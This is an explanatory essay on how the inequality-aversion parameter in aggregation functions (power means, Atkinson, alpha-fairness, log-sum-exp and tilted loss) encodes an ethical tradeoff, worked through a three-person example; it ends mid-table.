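# Smoothing parameters in aggregation functions as hidden ethical choices

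## Sum, worst-off and the parameter between them

An aggregation function turns a list of individual outcomes into one number, which can be used to rank options that affect people differently. Economists use these functions to compare income distributions, network engineers to divide bandwidth among users, and builders of machine-learning systems to train one model on errors that affect many people. Many of these functions have a parameter that sets how much extra weight to give people who have less. At one extreme the function adds up everyone's outcomes, and at the other it depends only on the person who does worst.

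Technical papers often present the parameter as something to tune. Its value also determines how much loss to some people the rule allows in exchange for gains to others, a tradeoff that philosophers and economists have long debated.

### Three people and three options

Suppose that a decision affects Ruth, Sam and Tess, and that there are three options.

| Option | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Average | Lowest |
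|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The entries under the names are utilities, numbers for how well an option turns out for each person. In practice, people have used the word for quite different things. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, which proposes a way to build fairness into automated decisions, Chen and Hooker (2022) allow utility to be a quantity of resources, a financial benefit or years of life adjusted for health, depending on the application.

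Moving from A to B gives Ruth 2 more units and leaves Sam and Tess with 5 fewer combined. Moving from B to C gives Ruth 1 more and leaves the other two with another 4 fewer combined. The open question is whether Ruth's gains justify their losses.

Utilitarian aggregation ranks options by the sum or average of utilities, so A comes first. Maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person, so C comes first. B is second under both rules, but it comes first under some rules between these two, such as multiplying the utilities, which gives 240 for A, 280 for B and 210 for C.

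Such rules rely on interpersonal comparison, the assumption that different people's utilities can be measured on the same scale. Adding utilities requires a unit to mean the same for Sam as for Ruth, because otherwise nobody can say that a loss of 5 outweighs a gain of 2. Maximin requires less in this case. It is enough to know that Ruth is the worst-off under every option, and that Ruth does better under B than under A, and better still under C.

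Economists call an aggregation function a social welfare function when it is used to judge how good an outcome is for the whole group. The arithmetic stays the same, but using it this way requires a moral defence. In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi defended the average by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the group. With the three people here, that observer would expect 8 from option A, more than from B or C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* includes the reply that a very cautious observer might end up close to maximin instead.

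The equally distributed equivalent makes these judgements easier to read. It is the level that, if all three people had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. Under utilitarian aggregation that level is 8 for option A, so (2, 10, 12) and (8, 8, 8) are equally good. Under maximin it is 2, so Sam and Tess could lose 18 units between them without making the outcome worse. Under multiplication it is about 6.2, the cube root of 240. Someone who ranks by the product would therefore give up an average of up to about 1.8 units per person to make everyone in option A equal.

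### What Rawls defended

Economists and computer scientists often call maximin "Rawlsian", after the American philosopher John Rawls, a convenient but somewhat misleading label. Rawls (1999) defended the difference principle in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. The principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for judging the basic structure of a society, its main political and economic institutions, from the position of a representative member of the least advantaged class, such as an unskilled worker. He measured that position by an index of primary goods (rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth), which he supposed a rational person wants whatever else they want. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the difference principle.

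The worst-off person in Rawls's sense need not be the person with the lowest utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later specified that the least advantaged are people who take part in social cooperation, and left care for severe disabilities to other principles. Maximin over utilities includes people with severe disabilities.

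Rawls would probably have refused to choose between A, B and C. He wrote that if someone asks in the abstract whether one way of dividing a given stock of things among particular people with known desires is better than another, "there is simply no answer to this question". He also avoided the name "maximin criterion" because he thought it belonged to a rule for choosing under great uncertainty and might suggest that his case rested on extreme aversion to risk. His case relies more on reciprocity, the idea that in a society that follows the difference principle, the better-off do not gain at the expense of the worse-off.

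Rawls did, however, illustrate what the parameter controls. He drew lines through equally just distributions on a graph with one person's position on each axis. Utilitarianism gives straight lines, while the difference principle gives right-angled ones, because an improvement for one person counts for nothing unless the other gains too. Rawls also sketched smooth curves between these, for the view that further benefits to a person matter less the further ahead that person is. He granted that this view is perhaps more plausible at first sight than his own. The parameter in an aggregation function sets how sharply the curves bend. "Rawlsian" is best read as a name for the right-angled limit, without implying that Rawls's arguments apply to the function.

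### One idea under several names

Work on intermediate rules began with incomes. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), the economist Hugh Dalton noted that people generally wanted less inequality but did not agree on how to measure it. He wanted to measure it by its effect on welfare. Tony Atkinson took up the idea in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), which defined inequality as the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent income falls short of average income. If the utilities in the example were incomes and multiplication were the rule, inequality would be 22 per cent in option A and 1 per cent in option C. Atkinson's function, a power mean, has one adjustable parameter for inequality aversion, and multiplication is the case where that parameter equals 1.

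*Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017) explains that Atkinson thought nobody could measure inequality as a purely objective statistical exercise, because a view about justice lies behind every measure. He wanted that view in the open, and his parameter made it explicit. When he compared countries, their ranking depended heavily on the parameter value he chose.

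The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. In 1976 he classified measures of inequality in political terms, as Developing Economics' *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017) recounts. "Rightist" measures stay the same when all incomes grow by the same percentage, "leftist" measures stay the same when all incomes grow by the same amount, and "centrist" ones lie between. This work produced two families of functions, Atkinson–Kolm–Sen for relative inequality and Kolm–Pollak for absolute inequality, which *Measuring Economic Inequalities* treats side by side. Computer scientists know the Kolm–Pollak function as log-sum-exp.

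Network engineers arrived at Atkinson's function while working on a different problem. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) looked for a way to share internet capacity fairly without help from the routers. They considered a network of two links and three users. One user's connection crosses both links, and the other two users need a different link each. If each link can carry 1 unit of traffic, the total is largest, at 2 units, when the long connection gets nothing. Max-min fairness, the engineers' name for maximin, gives everybody ½. Proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the rates, gives the long connection ⅓ and the others ⅔ each.

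Mo and Walrand wrote that the fair allocation here is "a matter of controversy". Equal shares are defensible, but they let the long connection use more of the network than any other. Mo and Walrand left the question open and defined a parameter α that gives proportional fairness at α = 1 and approaches max-min fairness as α grows. In *Width-Independence Beyond Linear Objectives*, Diakonikolas, Fazel and Orecchia (2018) traced the α-fair functions back to Atkinson and noted that maximising them gives Mo and Walrand's allocation.

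Many optimisation algorithms need derivatives, but the minimum of several numbers has kinks where it has no derivative. Programmers therefore replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, and a parameter t controls how close it is. Machine-learning researchers apply the same method to prediction errors and call it tilting.

| Symbol | Where it is common | Relation to inequality aversion η | Sum or average | Worst-off only |
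|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Power means | p = 1 − η | p = 1 | p → −∞ |
| ρ | Constant-elasticity functions in economics (some authors reverse the sign) | ρ = 1 − η | ρ = 1 | ρ → −∞ |
| η | Welfare economics | – | η = 0 | η → ∞ |
| ε | Atkinson's measure of income inequality | ε = η | ε = 0 | ε → ∞ |
| α | α-fairness in networks and operations research | α = η | α = 0 | α → ∞ |
| t | Log-sum-exp, smoothing, tilting | No fixed conversion | t → 0 | t → ∞ |

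The formulas are more alike than their inputs. Atkinson's function takes incomes, Mo and Walrand's takes transmission rates, and tilting takes errors. An argument for setting ε = 1 with incomes therefore does not by itself justify setting α = 1 with transmission rates.

### How the choice can be hidden

For Ruth, Sam and Tess, α = 0 ranks A first, α = 1 ranks B first and α = 3 ranks C first. The value of α therefore determines whether Ruth gets 2, 4 or 5, though an engineer who sees it in a configuration file may well treat it like any other numerical setting. Leaving the parameter out is also a choice, because a plain sum is the case α = 0.

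Sometimes nobody states the judgement. The Gini index is the most widely used measure of inequality in official statistics, and Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that it implies a particular social welfare function. That function weights incomes by rank, counting the largest once, the next largest twice, and so on down to the smallest. With those weights, option A scores 38, B 36 and C 34, so A wins. Public debates constantly rely on the Gini index, but Creedy finds almost no mention of the values involved.

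Engineering papers tend to state the parameter openly but not argue for the choice. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024), the aggregator, the body that makes the allocation, uses α to "tune the level of fairness". The sum is the "least fair" solution on this scale and max-min the "most fair". A utilitarian would reject that description and say that option A is fair because each person's gains and losses count equally. Using these labels means taking a side on what fairness is before anyone chooses α. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes α = 1 as "known to well-balance overall performance and fairness". That may be a sensible default for bandwidth, but the phrase gives no reason why this balance is right.

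A value can also follow from decisions that people made for other reasons. TCP, the protocol that controls most internet traffic, shares bandwidth in a way that corresponds to α = 2, according to Diakonikolas and colleagues. Its designers were trying to keep routers from overloading, years before Mo and Walrand defined α. An engineer might also lower α to make a program finish sooner, because for α above 1, the running-time bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove for their algorithm can grow with the cube of α. Lowering α also gives less priority to the people with least, perhaps without the engineer noticing. A change of units can have the same effect when the parameter is t.

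A parameter value that somebody has published and defended is not hidden, even if the defence is weak. One example is proportional fairness, which sets α to 1. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes α as an exchange rate between people and reviews the case for this setting. That case includes John Nash's 1950 derivation of the product rule from a short list of axioms about bargaining. The paper also identifies the argument's weak point, a strong axiom that rules out comparing one party's utilities with another's. Someone who thinks Ruth is plainly worse off than Sam can see that this is the axiom to reject.

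Chen and Hooker go further and argue that choosing a social welfare function obliges people to justify the trade-off openly. This seems too hopeful, since the energy and reinforcement-learning papers easily do without a justification. An explicit function does let other people ask for reasons and see what a different choice would have done. Chen and Hooker made such a comparison using a data set of 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks, whom they treated as applicants to a bank with a limited fund. They defined an applicant's utility as the loan multiplied by the predicted chance of repayment, and tried the sum, α = 0.5, α = 1 (proportional fairness) and maximin. Under the sum, older applicants received a larger share of the money they had asked for than applicants under 35 did. Under proportional fairness, these shares were more even, but the bank approved a smaller share of the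 requests overall.

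## The power mean and its exponent

A power mean is an average with an extra step at each end. It raises each person's utility to a power p, averages the results, and then takes the p-th root to return to the original units:

W = [(u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of n people. When p = 1, W is the ordinary average. When p = −1, W is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/u. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it contains 1/p. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, proves that W approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so mathematicians use that mean as the value of W at p = 0. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of the utilities, so it ranks options in the same order as the product. Computer scientists call the geometric mean of utilities Nash welfare.

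As p becomes more negative, the power mean approaches the minimum. With p = −10, Ruth's 2 under option A becomes about a thousandth, while Sam's 10 becomes a ten-billionth. Ruth's term makes up almost all of the average, so the final root gives a number close to 2.

| p | η = 1 − p | Name | A (2, 10, 12) | B (4, 7, 10) | C (5, 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Average | **8.00** | 7.00 | 6.00 |
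| 0.5 | 0.5 | – | **7.18** | 6.77 | 5.97 |
| 0 | 1 | Geometric mean, Nash welfare | 6.21 | **6.54** | 5.94 |
| −1 | 2 | Harmonic mean | 4.39 | **6.09** | 5.89 |
| −2 | 3 | – | 3.35 | 5.68 | **5.83** |
| −∞ | ∞ | Minimum | 2.00 | 4.00 | **5.00** |

Every option's score falls as p falls. Leinster proves that this always happens unless everyone has the same utility. Option A's score drops from 8 to 6.21, but nobody under it is worse off. W is the equally distributed equivalent, and a lower p means accepting a lower level of utility in exchange for equality. Scores are only comparable within a row.

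### The same function in other notations

Atkinson's function is this power mean with p = 1 − ε. His measure of inequality is 1 − (W / average). In option A, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases this measure from 22 to 45 per cent, even though what Ruth, Sam and Tess have does not change.

The α-fairness formula ranks options in the same order as the power mean with p = 1 − α. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* gives the score as the sum of u^(1−α) / (1−α) over everyone, where u is each person's utility, or the sum of the logarithms of the utilities when α = 1. Unlike the power mean, the formula has no final root, so its scores are not in units of utility.

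The division by 1 − α is easy to overlook, but leaving it out can reverse the ranking of the options. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), which studies algorithms for dividing items, explains that taking the root preserves the order of the sums when p is positive and reverses it when p is negative. At α = 2, the sums of reciprocals are 0.68 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.51 for C, and the smallest is the best. Dividing by −1 gives the best option the largest value. A programmer who left out the division and maximised the sum would choose A, the worst of the three for Ruth.

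Exponents above 1 allow a similar mistake. They make η negative, so a unit counts for more when it goes to someone who already has more. As p grows, W approaches the utility of the best-off person. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes this limit in a comparison of voting rules but describes it as largely representing unfairness.

When the numbers measure harms to be minimised, however, exponents above 1 give more weight to the worse-off. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, therefore uses p below 1 for welfare and p above 1 for "malfare", the aggregate of harms. Suppose two people can wait 5 minutes each, or one can wait 1 minute and the other 9. Both options average 5 minutes, but with p = 2 they score 5 and 6.4, so minimising the score gives equal waits. If the same numbers were benefits to be maximised, p = 2 would favour the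 unequal split.

### How much a gain counts

To see what the exponent does to particular people, suppose that person i's utility rises by a tiny amount. Differentiating W shows how much the score rises per unit:

(1/n) × (W / uᵢ)^η

The expression for person j is the same with uⱼ in place of uᵢ. Dividing one by the other cancels n and W, which leaves the relative weight of a gain to i compared with the same gain to j:

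(uⱼ / uᵢ)^η

Under option A, Sam has five times as much as Ruth. With η = 1, a small gain to Ruth therefore counts five times as much as the same gain to Sam, and with η = 2 it counts 25 times as much.

In his 1975 book on equality and efficiency, the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. He asked how much leakage people would tolerate before they stopped, as Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun’s bucket* recounts. The ratio above gives the answer for someone who ranks outcomes by a power mean.

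| η | Most to take from someone twice as well off to give 1 unit | Most to take from someone five times as well off to give 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 125 |

With η = 2, taking 4 units from someone twice as well off to give 1 is just acceptable, so three-quarters may be lost in the transfer. With η = 3, seven-eighths may be lost. No value of η above 0 corresponds to a single exchange rate, because the rate also depends on how far apart the two people are. Someone who finds 4 for 1 reasonable in this case may well balk at taking 25 for 1 from someone five times as well off, but a power mean that allows the first also allows the second.

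Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, warn that these rates hold only for very small transfers. Suppose one person has 10 units, another has 20, and η = 2. Giving a whole unit to the poorer person justifies taking about 3.1 from the richer one, less than the 4 in the table, because the gap narrows as the transfer proceeds. If the transfer continues until both have 13⅓, the richer person has lost 6⅔ and the poorer has gained 3⅓, so half of what was taken has leaked away, and the score is the same as at the start. So η = 2 means tolerating a leak of three-quarters on a tiny transfer and of one-half on a transfer that makes the two equal. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that people may choose a different η depending on which description they hear.

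### Where the decision changes

A power mean ignores who has which utility, which makes it easy to find the exponents at which the top-ranked option changes. Sam has 10 in option A and Tess has 10 in option B, so these two numbers cancel. What remains is a comparison of 2 and 12 with 4 and 7, and A and B tie when

2^p + 12^p = 4^p + 7^p

which happens at p = 0 for any four numbers, since both sides are then 2, and again at about p = 0.21. Only the second is a real tie, because at p = 0 the geometric mean takes over and puts B ahead. In the same way, the 7s in B and C cancel, and these options tie at about p = −1.55. A therefore wins for every p above about 0.21, B wins between about −1.55 and 0.21, and C wins below about −1.55. In terms of η, the switch points are about 0.79 and 2.55.

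Most changes to p in this example don't change which option ranks first. Lowering p from 1 to 0.25 leaves A in first place, and lowering it from −2 to −200 leaves C there. But lowering it from 0.22 to 0.20 changes the first-place option, which doubles Ruth's utility from 2 to 4 and lowers Sam's by 3 and Tess's by 2. At the switch point both options score about 6.6, so a report that gave only the scores would make the choice look unimportant.

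In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) found something similar in reinforcement learning, where software learns a rule for acting, called a policy, by trial and error. They note that a small change in p can produce a very different policy, but that a small set of policies can include one close to the best score for each p up to 1. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and must choose which of them a health worker should also call. A single policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best available score at every p tested, and a set of two achieved 98 per cent. A simulated taxi serving four routes needed ten policies to reach 99 per cent.

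An option can score close to the best and still distribute benefits differently. At p = 0, option A achieves 95 per cent of B's score but gives Ruth half as much as B does. The policies that Kim and colleagues computed for ARMMAN also benefited different age and education groups.

Sharp switches occur because there are only a few options. When a resource can be divided finely, every change in the exponent moves the outcome a little. In Mo and Walrand's network, the long connection's share is 1 / (1 + 2^(1/α)), which is 0.33 at α = 1, 0.41 at α = 2 and approaches 0.5 as α grows. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, modelled the selection of people from a large population for a benefit such as a job interview or a mortgage. The selection rate for a disadvantaged group rose as α increased. In a scenario where a third of that group would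 be harmed by getting a mortgage, the rate levelled off at two-thirds.

### Zero and below

The formula needs positive numbers. When p is 0 or below, one person with zero utility makes the whole score zero. The utilities (0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 100) then score the same, because the other two people's utilities no longer affect the result. This happens in a group of any size, so a town where one resident has 0 and everyone else has 1 also scores 0. When p is between 0 and 1, the score stays positive, but the weight on a person's next small gain grows without limit as that person's utility approaches zero.

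Negative utilities cause worse problems. With p = 0.5, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. With p = −1, it can be computed, but the utilities (−2, 10, 12) give about −9.5, which is lower than all three and so cannot be their average.

Real decisions often involve losses. Someone who gets a mortgage and cannot repay it may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. Chen, Hooker and Leben handle this by assuming that everyone's total utility is positive and, if necessary, adding a constant to all the utilities to make it so. Adding the constant brings the ratios between people's utilities closer to 1 and so weakens the priority that a given η provides.

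### The argument for p = 0

Much of the literature gives Nash welfare a special status. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it as the main example of a function that balances fairness and efficiency. The best-known argument for it is Nash's derivation of the product rule from axioms about bargaining. In his theory, two people who fail to agree each get a default outcome, and the rule maximises the product of their gains over that default.

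One axiom requires that the agreement not depend on the units used for each person's utility. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces this axiom to the assumption that nobody can meaningfully compare one person's utility with another's. If so, the size of Ruth's unit is arbitrary relative to Sam's. Multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by 10 multiplies each option's product by 10, so B still has the largest product. But the sums become 42 for A, 57 for B and 63 for C, so the utilitarian choice changes from A to C although nothing has changed for Ruth.

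Because of this property, engineers do not have to adjust the scales of different rewards before combining them. People who share a road or a power grid also have no reason to uniformly exaggerate how urgent their needs are, an advantage that *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) emphasises. That paper rejects the usual description of Nash welfare as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because a trade-off would require comparing people's utilities. It acknowledges, however, that in many one-off decisions a rule that ignores scale also ignores real differences in need and ends up allocating resources at random.

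Dividing items gives further support. Suppose Ruth and Sam share ten identical items, which Ruth values at 1 each and Sam at 100 each. Maximising the product (p = 0) gives them five each. With p = 0.5 Sam gets all ten, and with p = −1 Ruth gets nine. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (2026) proves that for every p up to 1 other than 0, maximising the power mean can fall arbitrarily far short of several standard tests of fair division, even when each person assigns only two different values to items. One test is whether anyone would still envy another person's bundle after any one item is removed from it. This test compares bundles using one person's values at a time, which builds in the assumption that scales do not matter, so it is unsurprising that p = 0, the only exponent that ignores scales, does best.

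*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* identifies this assumption as the weak point. The assumption also removes the question that the exponent was supposed to answer. Anyone who accepts it cannot describe η as a degree of priority for the worse-off, but Nash's reason for choosing p = 0 depends on it. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), a paper on bargaining theory, likewise finds the axiom about units questionable when a welfare function is given from outside the bargain. In *Fair bargains*, Mariotti derives Nash's solution from a principle of impartiality and presents it as fair arbitration, but the principle replaces a different axiom, so it does not answer this objection.

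The default outcome is also a problem. Suppose that without an agreement Ruth would have 1, Sam 5 and Tess 6. The products of their gains are then 30 for A, 24 for B and 4 for C, so A replaces B as the winner. Sam and Tess do better out of the bargain because they were better off before it began, and if that advantage was unfair, the unfairness carries over into the result.

If utilities are comparable after all, p = 0 has to be defended, like any other exponent, by the trade-offs it permits. Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose testing an exponent by how much one person, starting from equality, could lose for the sake of an unlimited gain to another. Suppose that two people have 10 each, so that the product is 100. If one of them rises to 1,000, the other can fall to 0.1 without lowering the score, and there is no floor above zero. With η = 2, neither can fall below 5, however much the other gains.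 Fleurbaey and Zambrano think it hard to defend taking all of someone's income for the sake of a billionaire, and conclude that η should be greater than 1, which rules out Nash welfare (p = 0, or η = 1).

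## Log-sum-exp and other smoothed minimums

Maximin is easy to state but awkward to optimise. Suppose an algorithm divides something between Ruth and Sam by adjusting a number x, so that Ruth gets 4 + x and Sam gets 6 − x. The lower of the two utilities rises until x = 1, when both have 5, and then falls. The graph has a kink at x = 1, because its slope jumps from 1 to −1. An algorithm that starts at 0 and moves uphill in steps of 0.3 ends up alternating between 0.9 and 1.2.

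The minimum also depends on only one person at a time. While Ruth is the worst-off, nothing that happens to Sam affects the score, so the algorithm gets no signal about how to help Sam. When a program learns from the errors of thousands of people, using the minimum wastes almost all the information.

The usual smooth replacement for the minimum is the soft-min, also known as log-sum-exp after its three operations:

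W = −(1/t) ln[(e^(−t·u₁) + e^(−t·u₂) + … + e^(−t·uₙ)) / n]

The sharpness t is positive. A person with low utility has a much larger exponential than one with high utility, so low utilities dominate the average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by t then returns the result to the original units. Kort and Bertsekas smoothed a maximum this way in 1972, as Li, Beirami and colleagues note in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020).

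As t approaches 0, W approaches the average. For small t it is roughly the average minus t/2 times the variance, a standard measure of spread. As t grows, W approaches the minimum. The worst-off person has the largest exponential, and the average of n exponentials lies between the largest one and one n-th of it. Taking logarithms and dividing by −t gives

minimum ≤ W ≤ minimum + (ln n)/t

With three people and t = 5, W is therefore at most 0.22 above the lowest utility.

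| t | A (2, 10, 12) | B (4, 7, 10) | C (5, 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 (average) | **8.00** | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | **7.01** | 6.70 | 5.97 |
| 0.25 | 5.61 | **6.28** | 5.92 |
| 0.5 | 4.15 | 5.71 | **5.84** |
| 1 | 3.10 | 5.05 | **5.69** |
| 5 | 2.22 | 4.22 | **5.22** |
| → ∞ (minimum) | 2.00 | 4.00 | **5.00** |

As with the power mean, the 10s in options A and B cancel, so A and B tie when e^(−2t) + e^(−12t) = e^(−4t) + e^(−7t), which happens when t is about 0.14. B and C tie when t is about 0.43, so A ranks first below 0.14, B between 0.14 and 0.43, and C above 0.43.

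Standard log-sum-exp routines leave out the division by n, which lowers every score by (ln n)/t. This doesn't change any ranking when the number of people is fixed, but it can when the options affect different numbers of people, or when the function is applied to groups and the number of groups changes. At t = 0.25, a plan that gives three people 6 each scores 1.6 without the division, while a plan that gives six people 7 each scores −0.2, so the second plan ranks lower only because it reaches more people. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) keep the 1/n in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* and include population independence among the properties that a measure of fair access needs.

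### Weights and an imaginary adversary

Differentiating W shows how much the score rises per unit when person i gains a tiny amount:

e^(−t·uᵢ) / (e^(−t·u₁) + … + e^(−t·uₙ))

These weights add up to 1 and are the same with or without the 1/n. Under option A with t = 0.25, Ruth has 82 per cent of the weight, Sam 11 per cent and Tess 7 per cent. Everyone has some effect on the algorithm, and people who are worse off have a larger effect.

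The ratio of person i's weight to person j's is e^(t(uⱼ − uᵢ)), which depends on how many units apart uᵢ and uⱼ are. As with the power mean, this ratio is an exchange rate for very small transfers.

| t | Most to take from someone 4 units better off to give 1 unit | Most to take from someone 8 units better off to give 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
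| 1 | 55 | 2,981 |

Under soft-min, doubling the gap between two people's levels squares the rate. Under a power mean, the rate depends on the ratio of their levels. If Ruth has 2 and Sam has 10, a power mean with η = 1 gives a rate of 5, and soft-min with t = 0.25 gives 7.4. If they have 102 and 110, the power mean's rate drops to 1.08, while soft-min's is still 7.4. If they have 20 and 100, the power mean's rate is 5 again, but soft-min's is nearly 500 million. So the two families reflect different views about when a gap is serious, and a value of t can't be interpreted without knowing the units.

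Soft-min also works with zero and negative utilities. For (−2, 10, 12), soft-min with t = 0.25 gives about 2.1, whereas the power mean with p = −1 gave the absurd score of −9.5.

There is another way to arrive at the same score. Imagine an adversary who wants the outcome to look as bad as possible and who can choose how much each person counts. The adversary picks weights q₁ to qₙ that add up to 1, and pays a charge for moving away from equal weights. The score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

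W = minimum over q of [(q₁u₁ + … + qₙuₙ) + (1/t) × (q₁ ln(n·q₁) + … + qₙ ln(n·qₙ))]

The second bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. It is 0 when the weights are equal and ln n when one person has all the weight. For option A with t = 0.25, the adversary's best choice is the weights above, 82, 11 and 7 per cent. They bring the weighted average down to 3.56 and add a charge of 2.04, for a total of 5.61 after rounding. Putting all the weight on Ruth would bring the average down to 2 but raise the charge to 4.39. A larger t makes the charge smaller, so the adversary puts more weight on Ruth.

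*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) gives this result for prediction errors and connects it with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains models to cope with data that differ from the training data. This connection gives a reason to use soft-min that doesn't depend on priority for the worse-off. A utilitarian who suspects that people like Ruth are more common in the population than in the data could choose the same function and set t according to the strength of that suspicion.

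### The Kolm–Pollak function

Soft-min with the 1/n factor is the Kolm–Pollak function of welfare economics, which rests on preferences that Kolm described in 1976. If everyone has the same utility, W equals that utility, so W is the equally distributed equivalent. For option A with t = 0.25, W is 5.61, while the average utility is 8. Someone who accepts this function and this value of t would give up to 2.39 units per person to make everyone equal.

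Horton and colleagues use the function to decide where to put supermarkets and polling places. Distance is a burden, so they reverse the sign of the parameter, which makes the equally distributed equivalent higher than the average. In one of their examples, four people travel an average distance of 100. If they travel 50, 75, 125 and 150, the equivalent distance is 107 at an inequality aversion of 1 and 113 at 2. If three of them travel nothing and the fourth travels 400, the equivalent distances are 143 and 191.

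One reason to prefer the Kolm–Pollak function to Atkinson's is that it gives the same ranking whether a planner measures a benefit or the matching burden. If the planner scores access as 100 minus distance, the soft-min of access is exactly 100 minus the smoothed maximum of distance. This identity does not hold for power means such as Atkinson's.

Horton and colleagues also have a computational reason for their choice. Each neighbourhood is assigned to exactly one site, so a program can calculate the exponential of every possible distance beforehand. This leaves a weighted sum that ordinary optimisation software can minimise. They solved city-sized problems this way, including one for New York with more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. Earlier researchers had been unable to solve problems of realistic size with Atkinson's function. Convenience is a legitimate reason to choose a function,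 but this choice also assumes that a gap of 8 units is equally serious at every level.

### Two ways to choose t

An engineer who regards soft-min as a stand-in for the minimum will choose t by how close the two are. To guarantee that W is within 0.1 of the lowest utility, the bound requires t to be about 11 for three people and about 138 for a million. This method is sensible for someone who has already decided on maximin. But as a judgement about trade-offs, t = 11 is extreme, because it permits taking utility from someone 1 unit better off than Ruth at a rate of nearly 60,000 units for each unit Ruth gains.

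Stable optimisation, by contrast, favours a lower t. Li and colleagues prove that the curvature of the smoothed function can grow in proportion to t, so an algorithm needs smaller steps and more of them. The slowdown can be modest. In their 2020 experiments, every t they tried needed at most about twice as many iterations as ordinary training. Still, an engineer whose program fails to converge has a good technical reason to lower t.

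A third person might begin with the trade-off and ask how much Sam should lose for Ruth's sake. Suppose this person would take at most 4 units from someone to give 1 unit to a person who is 4 units worse off. Then e^(4t) = 4, so t is about 0.35.

For Ruth, Sam and Tess, these approaches can lead to three different decisions. Choosing t for closeness to the minimum gives t = 11 and option C. An engineer who lowers t to 0.1 to help convergence gets option A. Choosing t by a judgement about trade-offs gives t = 0.35 and option B. Only this last approach starts from what people gain and lose. It also gives the same t for a million people as for three, because the exchange rate does not depend on n.

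Engineers can have a technical reason for using a minimum. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, explain that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal solutions, those where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose two people can have (0, 10), (4, 4) or (10, 0). If the weights sum to 1, (4, 4) scores 4 and at least one of the lopsided options scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4). Rules based on the worst result can reach every Pareto-optimal solution as the weights vary. An engineer might adopt one to find every available trade-off, without meaning to give the worst-off any priority.

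### Tilted risk minimisation

Machine-learning models usually learn by minimising their average error, or loss, over the training data. Li and colleagues proposed in 2020 to minimise a tilted loss instead:

R = (1/t) ln[(e^(t·f₁) + … + e^(t·fₙ)) / n]

Here f₁ to fₙ are the losses. If a person's utility is minus their loss, R equals −W, so minimising the tilted loss is the same as maximising soft-min. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such functions had a long history in other fields but had appeared only occasionally in machine learning. They prove that, for a standard class of models, increasing a positive t never raises the trained model's largest loss and never lowers its average loss.

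The parameter t can also be negative, which reverses the priority. The examples that the model fits worst then count least, which helps if those examples are mistakes. In one simulation, 80 of 100 people labelling images answered at random, and t = −2 removed their influence completely. But a large loss alone does not show whether a label is wrong or a person is unusual. If the badly fitted examples come from a minority that the model already serves poorly, a negative t gives them even less weight in training.

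One of the 2020 experiments compressed credit data about people with more and less education. The standard compression method can lose more information for one group than for the other. With t = 200, the two groups' losses were almost identical, as under a pure worst-group rule. With t = 10, a larger gap remained. Reducing the loss for the group with less education increased it for the group with more.

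In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which 23 sensors jointly trained a model to classify vehicles. Average accuracy was 85.3 per cent both with ordinary training and with t = 0.1, but t = 0.1 raised accuracy on the worst tenth of sensors from 42.1 to 70.7 per cent. This is a large improvement with no loss in average accuracy, though the experiment compared results across sensors rather than people.

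Another experiment, on an HIV-1 data set with a rare and a common class, shows what happens when t goes further.

| Training objective | Accuracy on rare class | Accuracy on common class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
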